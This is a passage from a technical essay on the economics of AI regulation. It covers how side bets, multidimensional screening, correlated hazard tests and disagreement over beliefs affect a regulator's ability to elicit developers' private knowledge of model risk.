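A regulator could try something similar by supplying test questions and keeping the answer key to itself. The developer would run its model on the questions and submit the answers without knowing which of them indicated danger. After settling the bet, the regulator could share the result so that the developer would learn of any hazard the test revealed.

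A regulator has much less control over an AI model than a seller has over an oil field. The developer built the model and can test it whenever it likes. Its experts may be able to identify the dangerous answers and change them before submitting them, or the company could submit answers from a weaker model. To rule this out, the regulator would have to verify which model produced the answers and prevent the developer from altering them. A regulator with that much access could run the test itself and settle the bet on the result.

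## When correlation between hazards helps

A regulator that tests a model for both cyber misuse and biological misuse may find neither hazard, one of them, or both. Looking at the results together helps the regulator learn about the developer only when different types of developer expect different patterns of results, and when the individual results would not already separate those types. Correlation between the hazards doesn't help on its own, and it can make a bet more expensive.

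### Two verified hazards

A bet on a single yes/no result could not protect the "medium" report when three developers put the chance of failure at 10%, 20% and 30%. Suppose an independent laboratory now tests for two hazards. Each developer gives both the same probability as before and thinks the results are independent of each other:

| Developer | Neither hazard | Exactly one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
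| Low-risk | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Medium-risk | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| High-risk | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Average of low and high | 65% | 30% | 5% |

The medium-risk developer's belief is no longer the average of the other two, so convex independence holds. In millions of dollars, the regulator can attach a bet to the "medium" report that pays the developer 640 if exactly one hazard appears, charges it 160 if neither does and charges it 2,560 if both do. A developer that puts the chance of each hazard at p values this bet at

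−4,000 × (p − 0.2)².

The medium-risk developer breaks even, and each of the others expects to lose 40. The bet therefore deters developers from falsely reporting "medium" when they would gain up to 40 by doing so.

The possible beliefs form a straight line with one test and an arc with two independent tests. No point on the arc is an average of other points on it. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) draws this arc in its study of how to score a forecast against several observations at once. Its observations are independent draws from one distribution, which describes two trials of the same test better than it describes tests for two different hazards. A second trial of the same test would work as well as a test for a second hazard, provided that its result was independent of the first. If the model either has the hazard or lacks it, repeating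 the test adds nothing, and a second hazard may be the only way to get a second observation.

The stakes are large because the arc is nearly straight. The medium-risk developer puts the chance of both hazards at 4%, while the average for the other two is 5%, and the bet depends on that difference of one percentage point. The regulator can use smaller stakes if the low-risk developer has some other reason not to report "medium". In the earlier example, medium safeguards cost 10, and a high-risk developer gained 30 by reporting "medium". A bet that pays 100 for exactly one hazard, charges 800 for both and pays nothing for neither is then enough. The high-risk developer expects to lose 30, which cancels its gain, and the low-risk developer expects to win 10, which only covers the safeguards.

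Such a bet also relies heavily on the assumption that the hazards are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the two results, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that the hazards always appear together. The chance of both is then

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If the medium-risk developer believed that ρ was 0.0625 while the others believed it was zero, it would put the chance of both hazards at 5%. Its belief would then be exactly the average of the other two, so no bet could protect its report. Few developers could say whether their hazards have a correlation of 0 or 0.06. Lopomo and colleagues prove that full extraction is still possible when each type's belief is known only to lie within some set, as long as convex independence holds for every way of picking one belief from each set. That condition fails if the medium-risk developer's set includes every correlation from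 0 to 0.0625.

Ignorance alone can produce this much correlation. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is low-risk or high-risk, and thinks the two equally likely, puts the chance of each hazard at 20% but the chance of both at 5%. Finding one hazard would make it suspect that the model was high-risk and raise its estimate of the other. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar idea: flipping a coin twice is enough to elicit how confident a forecaster is about the coin's bias. The regulator's bet would therefore stop the unsure developer from posing as one that had established a 20% risk. It would still not protect the unsure developer's own honest report.

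### When every developer expects the same correlation

Suppose all three developers agree that the hazards are correlated, and agree on ρ. The regulator can still deter a gain of 40, and the developer's possible losses remain 160 and 2,560. But the regulator has to pay much more when exactly one hazard appears:

| Correlation between the hazards (ρ) | Payment to the developer for exactly one hazard |
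|---|---|
| 0 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 2,640 |
| 0.9 | 18,640 |
| 1 | No bet works |

As the correlation between the hazards rises, the laboratory becomes less likely to find exactly one of them, so the prize for that result has to grow. At a correlation of 1, the laboratory always finds both hazards or neither. The result is then a single yes/no signal again, and testing for the second hazard is a waste of money. A correlation that every developer recognises therefore makes this bet harder to run.

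In other cases the regulator can ignore the pattern because separate bets are enough. Suppose the medium-risk developer puts the chance of the cyber hazard at 20% and the biological hazard at 10%, while the low-risk and high-risk developers still give both hazards 10% and 30% respectively. An average of the low-risk and high-risk beliefs always gives the two hazards equal probabilities, so the medium-risk belief can't be one. The regulator can attach two ordinary bets to the "medium" report:

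- On the cyber test, the developer receives 320 if the hazard appears and pays 80 if it doesn't.
- On the biological test, it receives 40 if the hazard is absent and pays 360 if it appears.

An honest medium-risk developer expects to break even on each bet. If a low-risk developer lies, it expects to lose 40 on the cyber test and break even on the biological one. If a high-risk developer lies, it expects to win 40 on the cyber test but lose 80 on the biological one, so it also expects to lose 40 overall. The most any developer can lose is 440. The contract works for any correlation between the hazards, because the expected value of two separate bets depends only on the probability of each hazard.

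### When developers expect different patterns

The pattern of correlation between hazards is most useful when developers know it and the regulator doesn't. For example, two companies might each have a model with one filter against cyber misuse and another against biological misuse. Both companies put the chance that attackers can get past any given filter at 20%. The first company has discovered that its two filters share a weakness, so anyone who gets past one will also get past the other. The second company's filters fail independently.

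| Developer | Neither filter fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent filters | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Shared weakness | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The difference matters because a regulator might be able to contain one kind of misuse at a time but not both at once, and both filters are five times as likely to fail together at the company with the shared weakness. The regulator can't tell the companies apart by using bets on a single filter, however high the stakes, because both companies give each filter a 20% chance of failing.

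A bet on whether exactly one filter fails separates the two companies. If a company reports that its filters are independent, the regulator can pay it 85 when exactly one filter fails and charge it 40 otherwise. An honest company breaks even on average, since it expects to win 0.32 × 85 = 27.2 and lose 0.68 × 40 = 27.2. The company with the shared weakness expects either both filters to fail or neither, so it would lose 40 by making this report. To deter a company with independent filters from reporting a shared weakness, the regulator can charge 125 for exactly one failure after that report. This charge costs an honest company nothing and a dishonest one 0.32 × 125 = 40 on average.

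These stakes are much smaller than 640 and 2,560 because the companies' beliefs about the chance of a double failure are far apart, differing by 16 percentage points. Differences of this kind most likely come from knowledge about causes, such as a shared filter, shared training data, or a technique that unlocks several dangerous abilities at once. Knowing that a model is generally more capable, and so somewhat more dangerous in every respect, would show up in the single results.

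### Gao's model of several goods

All of this assumes that someone other than the developer verifies the results. When the developer reports its own findings, the stakes are limited, and the regulator must decide whether to link its contracts for different hazards or write a separate one for each.

The closest economic model, from *Dynamic Decoupling in Multidimensional Screening* (Gao, 2025), extends Courty and Li's model of advance sales to a seller with several goods. The buyer starts with one piece of private information, its initial type γ, which determines how likely it is to value each good highly. It signs a contract, then learns its valuations θ = (θ¹, …, θⁿ) and reports them. Its total value is the sum of its values for the individual goods.

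The first result concerns the buyer's rent. Let G be the distribution of initial types and g its density. Let f(θ | γ) be the density of the valuations for a buyer of type γ, and f_γ the rate at which that density changes as γ rises. Let u(γ, θ) be what the buyer gains once it knows its valuations, before subtracting what it paid on signing. If the lowest type receives no rent, the average rent is

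E[ u(γ, θ) × (f_γ(θ | γ) / f(θ | γ)) × (1 − G(γ)) / g(γ) ].

The middle factor measures how strongly the valuations indicate a slightly higher initial type. If the valuations are equally likely for every initial type, this factor is zero and the buyer earns no rent on them, consistent with Eső and Szentes's result on new information. The last factor compares the number of types above γ with the number at γ. It appears because any rent the seller gives one type must also go to every higher type, which could otherwise imitate the lower one.

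Gao then asks when this rent can be split up good by good. The key condition is *invariant dependence*, which means that the valuations move together in the same way for every initial type. More exactly, if each valuation is replaced by its percentile among the values it could have taken for the buyer's own type, the joint distribution of these percentiles does not change with γ. The valuations may still be higher for some types than for others, and they may be strongly correlated.

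Under invariant dependence, the seller's expected profit is the expected sum, over the goods the buyer receives, of

φʲ(γ, θʲ) = θʲ + (Fʲ_γ(θʲ | γ) / fʲ(θʲ | γ)) × (1 − G(γ)) / g(γ).

Here Fʲ is the distribution of the valuation of good j alone, fʲ is its density, and Fʲ_γ is the rate at which Fʲ changes with γ. The good's *virtual value*, φʲ, is what the seller earns by supplying it after subtracting the rent that this creates for higher types. It does not depend on any other good.

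Gao's theorem needs two more conditions. A higher initial type must make higher valuations more likely for every good, and each good's virtual value must rise with both the initial type and the valuation. Under all three conditions, the seller can do no better than offer the best separate contract for each good. In each contract, the buyer pays an upfront fee for the option to buy the good later at a set price. A buyer with a higher initial type pays a higher fee and gets a lower price. The correlation between the goods does not affect the profit. *Multidimensional Sequential Screening* (revised May 2026) states the same conclusion.

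Invariant dependence can hold even when a buyer's early information bears on all of its valuations. In one of Gao's examples, the valuations are normally distributed and the early information is a noisy weighted sum of them. This information shifts the buyer's expectations, but the remaining correlation between the valuations is the same whatever the buyer learns. An AI developer that ran one broad test early on, and expected the later scores to be normally distributed, would be in the same position. A high early score would raise its forecasts for both cyber and biological danger, but a regulator would gain nothing by linking the two contracts.

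### An example where dependence changes

A March 2026 version of Gao's paper also includes a case that violates the condition. There are two goods, and the buyer's initial type v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Each good is worth v plus a shock that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. For buyers with v below 1/4, the two shocks are always opposite, so if one good is worth 0.3 more than expected, the other is worth 0.3 less. For buyers with v above 1/4, the two shocks are always equal.

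Separate contracts charge a type-v buyer v² upfront for each good and then a price of 1/2 − v. They earn the seller 1/3 on average. At these prices, a buyer with v below 1/4 never wants both goods, because a large positive shock to one means a large negative shock to the other. The seller can therefore forbid these buyers from taking both without hurting anyone who reports their type honestly. A buyer with v above 1/4 wants both goods or neither, so the restriction makes posing as a lower type much less attractive, and the seller can charge the higher types more.

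Gao gives a profit of 19/48 for this menu, with a premium of 1/8. A further change lowers the price at which the low types can buy their one good, and Gao puts the resulting profit at 157/384. But both menus, as printed, charge too high a premium. A buyer with v = 1/4 would gain 1/24 by claiming to be at 1/12 under the earlier menu, and 1/16 by claiming to be at 0 under the later one. Honest reporting requires premiums of 1/12 and 1/16, which reduce the profits somewhat:

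| Menu | Profit in Gao's paper | Profit with the premium corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | 1/3 (0.333) | no premium |
| Low types may buy only one good | 19/48 (0.396) | 3/8 (0.375) |
| The same, at a lower price | 157/384 (0.409) | 25/64 (0.391) |

The corrected figures still beat separate contracts, so the example still works. A simpler menu does better than any of these. Buyers who report a v below 1/4 pay 1/4 and must take exactly one good, while the others face the separate contracts plus the premium of 1/8. Buyers with v below 1/4 value their better good at v + 1/4 on average, so they are willing to pay. A buyer with v = 1/4 always values the goods equally, so one good is worth only 1/4 on average to that buyer, who gains nothing by reporting a lower v. This menu earns 5/12, or 0.417.

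If every buyer received each good whenever it was worth more than zero, the total surplus would be 7/12, or 0.583. Linking the contracts in these menus thus recovers at most a third of the shortfall. Gao leaves open whether the 157/384 menu is the best possible. It is not, because the 5/12 menu does better, but the best menu remains unknown.

The example also departs from the general model's assumption of full support, under which every combination of valuations is possible for every initial type. In the example, anyone who knows v and one valuation can work out the other. A regulator should not expect hazards to be so rigidly related. If the dependence were looser, the restriction to one good would still help somewhat, because a high type would often want both goods, but the seller would also lose sales to low types that happened to want both.

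### From goods to permissions

For an AI developer, each good would be a permission to deploy. One might cover a model's cybersecurity features and another its biology features. The developer signs before testing, learns what each release would be worth to it, and pays for the permissions it wants. Under Gao's conditions, the regulator would offer a separate fee and price for each permission.

A regulator isn't trying to maximise revenue, though. Following a common approach in regulatory economics, Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give the regulator a weight α, between 0 and 1, for how much it values a dollar of the firm's rent compared with a dollar for the public. Suppose each permission also does the public a known expected harm h. With the valuations in Gao's example but invariant dependence, the best price for a permission becomes

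h + (1 − α) × (1/2 − v).

If α, the weight on the developer's rent, is 1, the price equals the harm. Each developer then takes a permission only when it is worth more than the harm it causes, and the regulator has no reason to elicit the developer's initial type. As α falls, the contract becomes more like one a seller would offer.

The formula does not fully carry over to AI releases. It assumes the regulator knows the harm, but here the developer knows how dangerous a release is and the regulator doesn't. If the most dangerous features are also the most profitable, selling permission at a price gives it to exactly the developers that should not have it. Help with hacking and help with biology might also do more damage together than the sum of their separate harms, and the regulator would then want to link the permissions even under invariant dependence.

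Gao's buyer also has only one piece of initial information, which raises or lowers its expectations for all goods together, whereas a developer may know from the start that its model is strong at hacking and weak at biology. It may also be impractical to grant permissions separately, because a general-purpose model's abilities are hard to release one at a time. All-or-nothing approval corresponds to *pure bundling* in economics. *Multidimensional Screening With Precise Seller Information* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2026) finds that pure bundling always beats separate sales when the seller already has sufficiently precise information about the buyer's valuations, and that it does essentially as well as the best possible contract. So if a regulator can be treated as a seller, one that already knew a lot about a model might lose little by offering a single licence for everything.

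### One developer or two reporters

A developer that signs only after running its tests already knows about every hazard. Armstrong and Sappington analyse a regulated firm in this position. The firm makes two products, knows whether the cost of each is high or low, and gains by exaggerating those costs. The regulator sets prices and pays the firm.

Correlation does affect the best contract here, but strong positive correlation favours regulating the products separately. If each cost is equally likely to be high or low, separate regulation is best once the two costs match at least two thirds of the time. When the costs are independent, the regulator does better by basing each product's price on both costs. Compared with separate regulation, it halves the markup on a high-cost product if the other product's cost is low, and raises it by half if both costs are high. The firm then earns less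 rent by claiming that both costs are high, because the higher prices reduce sales. A developer that knew what it would cost to guard against each hazard, and exaggerated those costs to avoid the work, would pose a similar problem.

The same correlation is much more valuable when two firms each know one of the costs, because the regulator can then use each firm's report to settle the other's bet, as it could with rival developers. Armstrong and Sappington say that if the regulator can't impose losses on the firms, it should have each firm make one product only when the correlation is high enough, and otherwise have one firm make both.

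For AI, this suggests giving the cyber and biological evaluations to different outside laboratories. If the hazards tend to appear together in ways that only testers can see, each laboratory's finding is evidence about the other's. But a developer that reports both findings itself can make them agree.

The order of testing matters too. In a footnote, Armstrong and Sappington describe a study by Riordan and Sappington in which production has two stages and the cost of the second becomes known only after the first. If the costs are positively correlated, a single firm has more reason to exaggerate the first cost, because a high report is also treated as evidence of high costs later. Negative correlation can weaken that incentive. Similarly, if cyber and biological hazards were positively correlated, a developer that reported no cyber hazard would also be forecasting good results from its later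 biological tests, and might get easier terms for both.

### Linking a developer's own reports

The example of the two companies with filters shows how much a regulator can gain by linking reports on different hazards. Suppose no outside laboratory is available, so each company tests its own filters after signing and reports which ones attackers can get past. As in the earlier safeguard example, repairing a filter is worth 20 to the company if the filter is weak and −30 if it isn't.

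If the regulator writes a separate contract for each filter, both companies expect to pay the same amount whatever the terms, because both expect to report 0.4 weak filters. Full extraction is therefore possible only if their private surpluses are equal.

Now let the payment depend on both reports. In the contract for the company with independent filters, the regulator pays 30 for a report of exactly one weak filter and 10 for a report that both are weak. These payments keep the second report honest, if only just. A company with two weak filters ends up 50 ahead whether it reports both or only one, and a company with none breaks even whether it reports none or makes one up. The company with independent filters expects to receive

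0.32 × 30 + 0.04 × 10 = 10,

while the company with the shared weakness expects only 0.2 × 10 = 2. The regulator can raise the upfront fee by 10, so that the honest company is no better off than without the payments and an imitator is 8 worse off.

The contract for the company with the shared weakness works the other way. It charges 20 for a report of exactly one weak filter and pays 10 for a report of two. An honest company expects to receive 2, which the regulator takes back through a fee of 2. A company with independent filters would expect to pay 6 plus the fee, so lying would also leave it 8 worse off.

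Joint payments can therefore extract the full surplus if the two companies' private surpluses differ by no more than 8. This limit is the difference in the chance of a double failure, 16 percentage points, multiplied by 50, the distance between −30 and 20. If the shared weakness were only partial, with a correlation of 0.5, the limit would fall to 4.

Joint payments would not help with ordinary low-risk and high-risk developers. Suppose two hazards are independent, and each is 10% likely for the low-risk developer and 30% likely for the high-risk one. The high-risk developer is more likely to find at least one hazard (51% against 19%) and to find both (9% against 1%). To deter it from posing as low-risk, the regulator should set the highest charge per reported hazard that still keeps reports honest, which is 20. Two separate contracts can do that. With or without joint payments, full extraction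 is possible only if the high-risk developer's private surplus minus the low-risk developer's is between −12 and 8.

In this two-hazard setting, when both hazards are equally likely for any given type, joint payments beat separate ones only if one type is more likely than the other to find at least one hazard but less likely to find both. The companies with filters meet this condition. The company with independent filters has a 36% chance of having at least one weak filter, compared with 20% for the other company, and a 4% chance of having two, compared with 20%.

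## When regulator and developer start from different beliefs

Every bet described so far requires the regulator to know what each type of developer believes. In the running example, the regulator can't tell whether a developer is low-risk or high-risk, but it knows that low-risk developers put the chance of an incident at 10% and high-risk ones at 30%. It also treats these figures as correct, so if a developer reveals that it is high-risk, the regulator concludes that the chance of an incident is 30%. Economists justify both assumptions by positing a *common prior*, which means that the two sides start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have since received different information.

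Suppose both sides think a new model is 20% likely to have a dangerous flaw. The developer then runs a private test and gets a bad result, which is four times as likely if the flaw is present as if it is absent. The developer's estimate should rise to 50%. The regulator hasn't seen the result, but it can do the same calculation, so it knows that a developer with a bad result would estimate 50%. If the developer reports that figure honestly, the regulator should adopt it too.

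If the developer instead started at 5%, the same bad result raises its estimate only to about 17%. The two sides still agree on how likely each test result is with and without the flaw. In *Trade and Information*, the economist Stephen Morris calls such beliefs *concordant*, a weaker condition than a common prior. But a regulator that doesn't know where the developer started can't tell from its report what the test showed. A developer that reports 17% might have started at 5% and seen a bad result, or started at 20% and seen a result that barely changed its estimate.

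### Sincere mistakes and the 20/180 bet

In the running example, a developer that reports "low" takes a bet that pays it $20 million if there is no incident and costs it $180 million if there is one. If the developer puts the chance of an incident at p, the bet is worth 20 − 200p million dollars to it.

A developer might sincerely believe that its model carries an 8% risk when the true figure is 30%. It expects to gain 4 from the bet and also avoids the safeguards, so it reports "low". The report is honest, but the regulator learns only what the developer believes and leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. On average the regulator will win 40 from this developer, but if an incident would do 200 of harm, the public can expect to lose 60.

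The regulator can't solve this by changing the odds. Any bet that breaks even on average if the probability of an incident is 10%, and loses money if it is 30%, looks profitable to anyone who believes it is 8%. A fine for false statements wouldn't help either, because the developer said what it believed.

The opposite mistake drives away or burdens low-risk developers. Suppose one puts the chance of an incident at 12%, where the regulator assumed 10%. The developer then expects to lose 4 on the bet. If the contract is voluntary, like the EU code, the developer refuses. If it must accept to release its model, it takes the bet and bears an expected cost that a fully informed regulator wouldn't impose.

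With a common prior, the regulator could raise the stakes at no cost to honest developers. Without one, larger stakes magnify both errors:

| Developer's belief | Bet of 20 against 180 | Bet of 100 against 900 | Bet of 200 against 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +4 | +20 | +40 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | −4 | −20 | −40 |
| 30% | −40 | −200 | −400 |

At the largest stakes, the developer that believes the probability is 12% would do just as well to report "high" and spend 40 on safeguards it doesn't need.

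The size of the error follows from the earlier formula for the stakes. If an honest developer's probability is higher than the regulator assumed by an amount e, the smallest bet that works costs it

G × e / (q − p),

where G is the gain from lying, and p and q are the beliefs that the regulator attributes to the honest developer and its imitator. When p and q are 10% and 30%, a mistake of one percentage point costs the developer 2. When they are 10% and 12%, the same mistake costs it 20. So the regulator needs the most precise knowledge of developers' beliefs when those beliefs are close together, which is also when bets have to be largest.

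### Why open disagreement leads to unlimited bets

Suppose the regulator thinks an incident is 30% likely, the developer thinks it is 8% likely, and neither changes its mind on hearing the other's view. The regulator offers a bet that pays the developer 19 if there is no incident and charges it 81 if there is one. The developer expects to gain 0.92 × 19 − 0.08 × 81 = 11, and the regulator expects to gain 0.3 × 81 − 0.7 × 19 = 11. Doubling the stakes doubles both expected gains, so if both are risk-neutral, neither would ever want to stop raising the stakes.

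If the regulator and developer share a prior, they can't both expect to profit from a side bet, because whatever one wins the other loses. Private information doesn't change this, because an offer to bet is evidence of what the bettor knows. If a developer were eager to bet against an incident, a regulator with the same prior would infer that the developer had seen reassuring tests, and would lower its estimate of the risk until the bet no longer looked attractive.

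Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, made this argument precise. They considered risk-averse traders who receive private information after making every trade that their initial beliefs make worthwhile. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade, they can't agree on any further trade. Concordant beliefs are enough for this result, because the traders have already bet on their initial disagreements. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* notes that David Kreps and Jean Tirole extended a simpler no-trade result, which assumes a common prior, to risk-neutral traders. The theorem on full surplus extraction also assumes risk neutrality.

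Crémer and McLean's side bets are consistent with this, since an honest agent expects to break even on them. But a principal that wanted only money, and disagreed with the agent, could expect to win more than the whole surplus by speculating against the agent. There would be no best contract, because the principal would always expect to win more from a larger bet. In practice, risk aversion and limited funds would limit the stakes. A safety regulator shouldn't want to speculate anyway, because it would be staking public money on being a better forecaster than the developer.

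### Taxing an optimistic developer

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model regulation under this kind of disagreement. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their products will do, that the regulator can't observe the developers' beliefs, and that talking wouldn't bring the two sides closer to agreement. As evidence that such disagreement is common, they cite the split among leading AI researchers, where Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown.

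The model has two periods and one developer, which can sell its product to any share of the population. Each user benefits from the product and pays the developer for it, but each user's activity harms everyone else by an unknown amount. The developer suffers no more of this harm than a single household does, and may suffer none. In the first period, it can release the product to a limited group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call a beta test. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to reveal how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer can release the product to everyone or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a test.

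Without regulation, the developer releases the product too readily. When it runs a test, it includes too many people, because it ignores most of the harm the test might do.

Economists' standard remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. One version, much like strict liability, charges for the harm that actually occurs. This works perfectly if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, because the developer's profit then rises and falls with social welfare. But an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. In the running example, suppose the developer is liable for 200 if there is an incident. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 30% expects to pay 60, so it would rather spend 40 on safeguards. One that puts the chance at 8% expects to pay only 16, so it doesn't add them.

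An illustration with their formulas shows how sensitive a beta test is to optimism. Suppose a product is worth 10 to each user and does either 2 or 30 of harm to others per user. Society thinks the two levels of harm are equally likely, so it expects harm of 16 and doesn't want a general release yet. Suppose also that the chance that a test reveals the true harm is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, and that both periods count equally. Testing on a share m of the population then costs society 6m, because each participant is expected to do 16 of harm for a benefit of 10. It brings a benefit of 4√m, because half of all informative tests will lead to a release worth 8 per person. The best share is one ninth. A developer that pays for realised harm chooses differently if it is more optimistic:

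| Developer's probability of the greater harm | Share of the population in its test | Net benefit per person, on society's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as society's) | 11% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 56% | −0.38 |
| 20% | 100% | −2.00 |

A difference of ten percentage points is enough to turn a useful experiment into a harmful one.

The other version of the tax charges in advance for the harm that the regulator expects. The developer's bill is then fixed, so its estimate of the harm to the public no longer matters, but its estimate of the harm to itself still does. Suppose an incident would do 200 of harm to the public and 20 to the developer. At a probability of 30%, the regulator expects total harm of 66. If it charges the developer 60, it is relying on the developer to take account of the other 6. If the developer puts the probability at 8%, it takes account of only 1.6, so the tax needs to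 be 64.4 to bring the total to 66.

The right tax is therefore higher for optimists, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would respond by pretending to be pessimistic. In this example, the developer would claim to believe 30% and save 4.4. (In the running example it gains by understating the risk, but here it gains by overstating it.)

The first-period tax needs another correction because an optimistic developer thinks a test is more likely to lead to a profitable release, and so overestimates the value of testing. The regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to make this correction too, even if the developer suffered none of the harm itself.

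If those beliefs are private, a simple tax on each user still works after the test. The regulator charges nothing if the results show that the product is beneficial and takes all the revenue if they show that it is harmful. Before the test, the regulator has to set a single tax rate for developers with different beliefs. It can choose a rate that suits them on average, but some will still test on too many people and others on too few.

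### Limited testing, then approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set limits instead of taxes. Before release, the regulator compares the product's benefits with the harm it expects, using its own beliefs. If the benefits are larger, it allows a full release. Otherwise, it allows only a test with a maximum number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

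This rule achieves the social optimum in the model without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. Every developer wants to test on more people than the regulator would like, so each tests on exactly the maximum. In the illustration, all three developers would test on one ninth of the population. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from these numbers would have the same effect.

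The regulator still has to estimate how much the product is worth to users, how likely each level of harm is, and how much a test of a given size will reveal. It also has to see the results and be able to reverse the first release. If it can't reverse the release, the rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid the product based on the regulator's current beliefs. This would happen if a developer published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

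"Optimal" here also means optimal according to society's beliefs. Suppose the developer in the table that put the chance of the greater harm at 20% is right. A full release would then be worth 8.8 per person over the two periods, compared with only 2.4 under the two-stage rule.

The rule never elicits the developer's private knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues say explicitly that they don't use the test to tell types of developer apart. In their model, the test produces information that neither side had, and the two sides differ because they honestly disagree, not because the developer knows more. In the running example, the developer does know more. A regulator that thought low-risk and high-risk developers equally common would put the chance of an incident at 20%. If an incident would do 250 of harm, the regulator would expect harm of 50 from any model without safeguards, which is more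 than the safeguards cost. It would therefore restrict even the low-risk developers, whose models would do an expected 25 of harm, though a side bet could have exempted them.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that neither approach is best everywhere. They say liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce damages, while testing and approval become more attractive when disagreement is large and liability is hard to enforce. Their ranking has changed. A 2023 version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, found that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability.

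A regulator could also combine the two-stage rule with a side bet, though Guerreiro and colleagues don't analyse this. The developer would bet on the result of a limited test before it began. The bet would discourage a developer that knew its model was dangerous from claiming otherwise, and the test could reveal a sincere mistake before the model reached everyone. This seems to me more promising than using either alone, but low-risk developers would also have to go through the test.

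### When the regulator knows only a range of beliefs

The mistakes in the 20/180 bet arose because the regulator designed it for exact beliefs. It could instead allow for a range. Suppose it knows that low-risk developers believe something between 8% and 12%, and high-risk ones something between 28% and 32%. It can design the bet for the two closest beliefs, 12% and 28%. A developer that reports "low" then receives 30 if there is no incident and pays 220 if there is one:

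| Belief | Low-risk, 8% | Low-risk, 10% | Low-risk, 12% | High-risk, 28% | High-risk, 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result of the bet | +10 | +5 | 0 | −40 | −50 |

Every honest developer will accept the bet, and high-risk developers don't gain by lying. The drawback is that most low-risk developers now expect to make a little money from it.

The condition from Lopomo and colleagues that came up with the two hazards says when this works in general. Let Π(t) be the set of beliefs that type t might hold, and let co(A) stand for all the weighted averages of beliefs in a set A. Full extraction is possible if

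Π(t) ∩ co( ∪ Π(s) ) = ∅ for every type t,

where the union covers every type s other than t. In words, no belief that a type might hold is an average of beliefs that the other types might hold. With two types and a yes/no signal, this just means that their ranges don't overlap.

"Full extraction" has a looser meaning here. An honest type must expect to at least break even under every belief in its set, and to exactly break even under at least one. In the table, only a low-risk developer that believes 12% gets no rent.

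Lopomo and colleagues show that, for any beliefs that satisfy ordinary convex independence, full extraction remains possible when a small amount of uncertainty is added and fails when the amount is large. They measure uncertainty by a number ε. The regulator assigns each type a central belief but allows that the type's true belief may be a mixture, with weight 1 − ε on the central belief and weight ε on any other belief. For central beliefs of 10% and 30%, the two ranges of possible beliefs meet when ε is one sixth, and at that point no bet works.

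The regulator would probably give up before then. If ε is 10%, low-risk developers might believe anything from 9% to 19%, and high-risk ones anything from 27% to 37%. The bet that deters every liar without driving away any honest developer pays 95 and charges 405. A low-risk developer that believes 10% expects to make 45 from it. In the first table of the running example, the regulator could instead pay a high-risk developer 40 to report honestly, so the bet now costs more than the rent it was supposed to avoid.

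Lopomo and colleagues explain a related result by Chen and Xiong about small errors in the prior. If a contract of the kind they study extracts nearly all the surplus under one prior, it also does so under any prior close enough to it. The result doesn't establish how close a real regulator's estimate would be.

No bet can separate two types that might hold the same belief, just as none could separate the earlier developers with the same beliefs but different costs. A large overlap restricts the regulator further. Suppose both types might hold any belief between 15% and 20%. At each of those beliefs, a low-risk developer must not prefer the contract for "high" reports, and a high-risk developer must not prefer the one for "low" reports. The two contracts must therefore be worth the same at every belief in that range. Two payment schemes on a yes/no signal are identical if they have the same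 expected value at two different probabilities, so the regulator can offer only one contract. Lopomo and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes when the shared beliefs are varied enough. If the type with the smallest surplus might also hold the regulator's own belief, the regulator can do no better than a flat fee.

In the running example, the developer's total result, including safeguards, would have to be the same after either report. This happens only under rules like the last two in the first table (a fee of 40 on "low" reports, or a payment of 40 for "high" ones). If developers disagree about AI risk even roughly as widely as Hinton and LeCun do, such overlaps are likely.

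A set of beliefs can also describe a developer that hasn't settled on a single probability. Its staff might be willing to say only that the risk from a new kind of model is between 5% and 15%. Lopomo and colleagues show that their condition also covers this case if the developer prefers one contract to another only when the first is better at every probability in the range.

### Learning what developers believe from samples

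The regulator might learn what it needs from past cases. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, study a seller that doesn't know how its bidders' valuations are distributed. The seller has a finite list of possible distributions that includes the true one, and it can draw independent samples from the true distribution.

Fu and colleagues show that using the samples to guess the distribution, then running the best auction for that guess, can work badly. However many samples the seller has, it can't reliably tell apart some pairs of distributions that call for very different auctions. If it guesses wrong, some bidders may expect to lose money, like the developer that believed 12%.

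Their solution is to make the side bets themselves depend on the samples. If each distribution on the list satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition, the seller can then extract the full surplus under all of them with

m − d + 1

samples, where m is the number of distributions on the list and d is the dimension of the linear space they span. If no distribution on the list is a linear combination of the others, d equals m and one sample is enough. The published version, *Full surplus extraction from samples* (2021), notes that this bound is tight, and that the samples serve to set the payments and not to infer the distribution.

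It may seem surprising that one sample can do so much. A simplified case for a regulator shows how. Suppose developers know which of two situations they are in, but the regulator doesn't:

| Situation | Low-risk developers' incident rate | High-risk developers' incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% |

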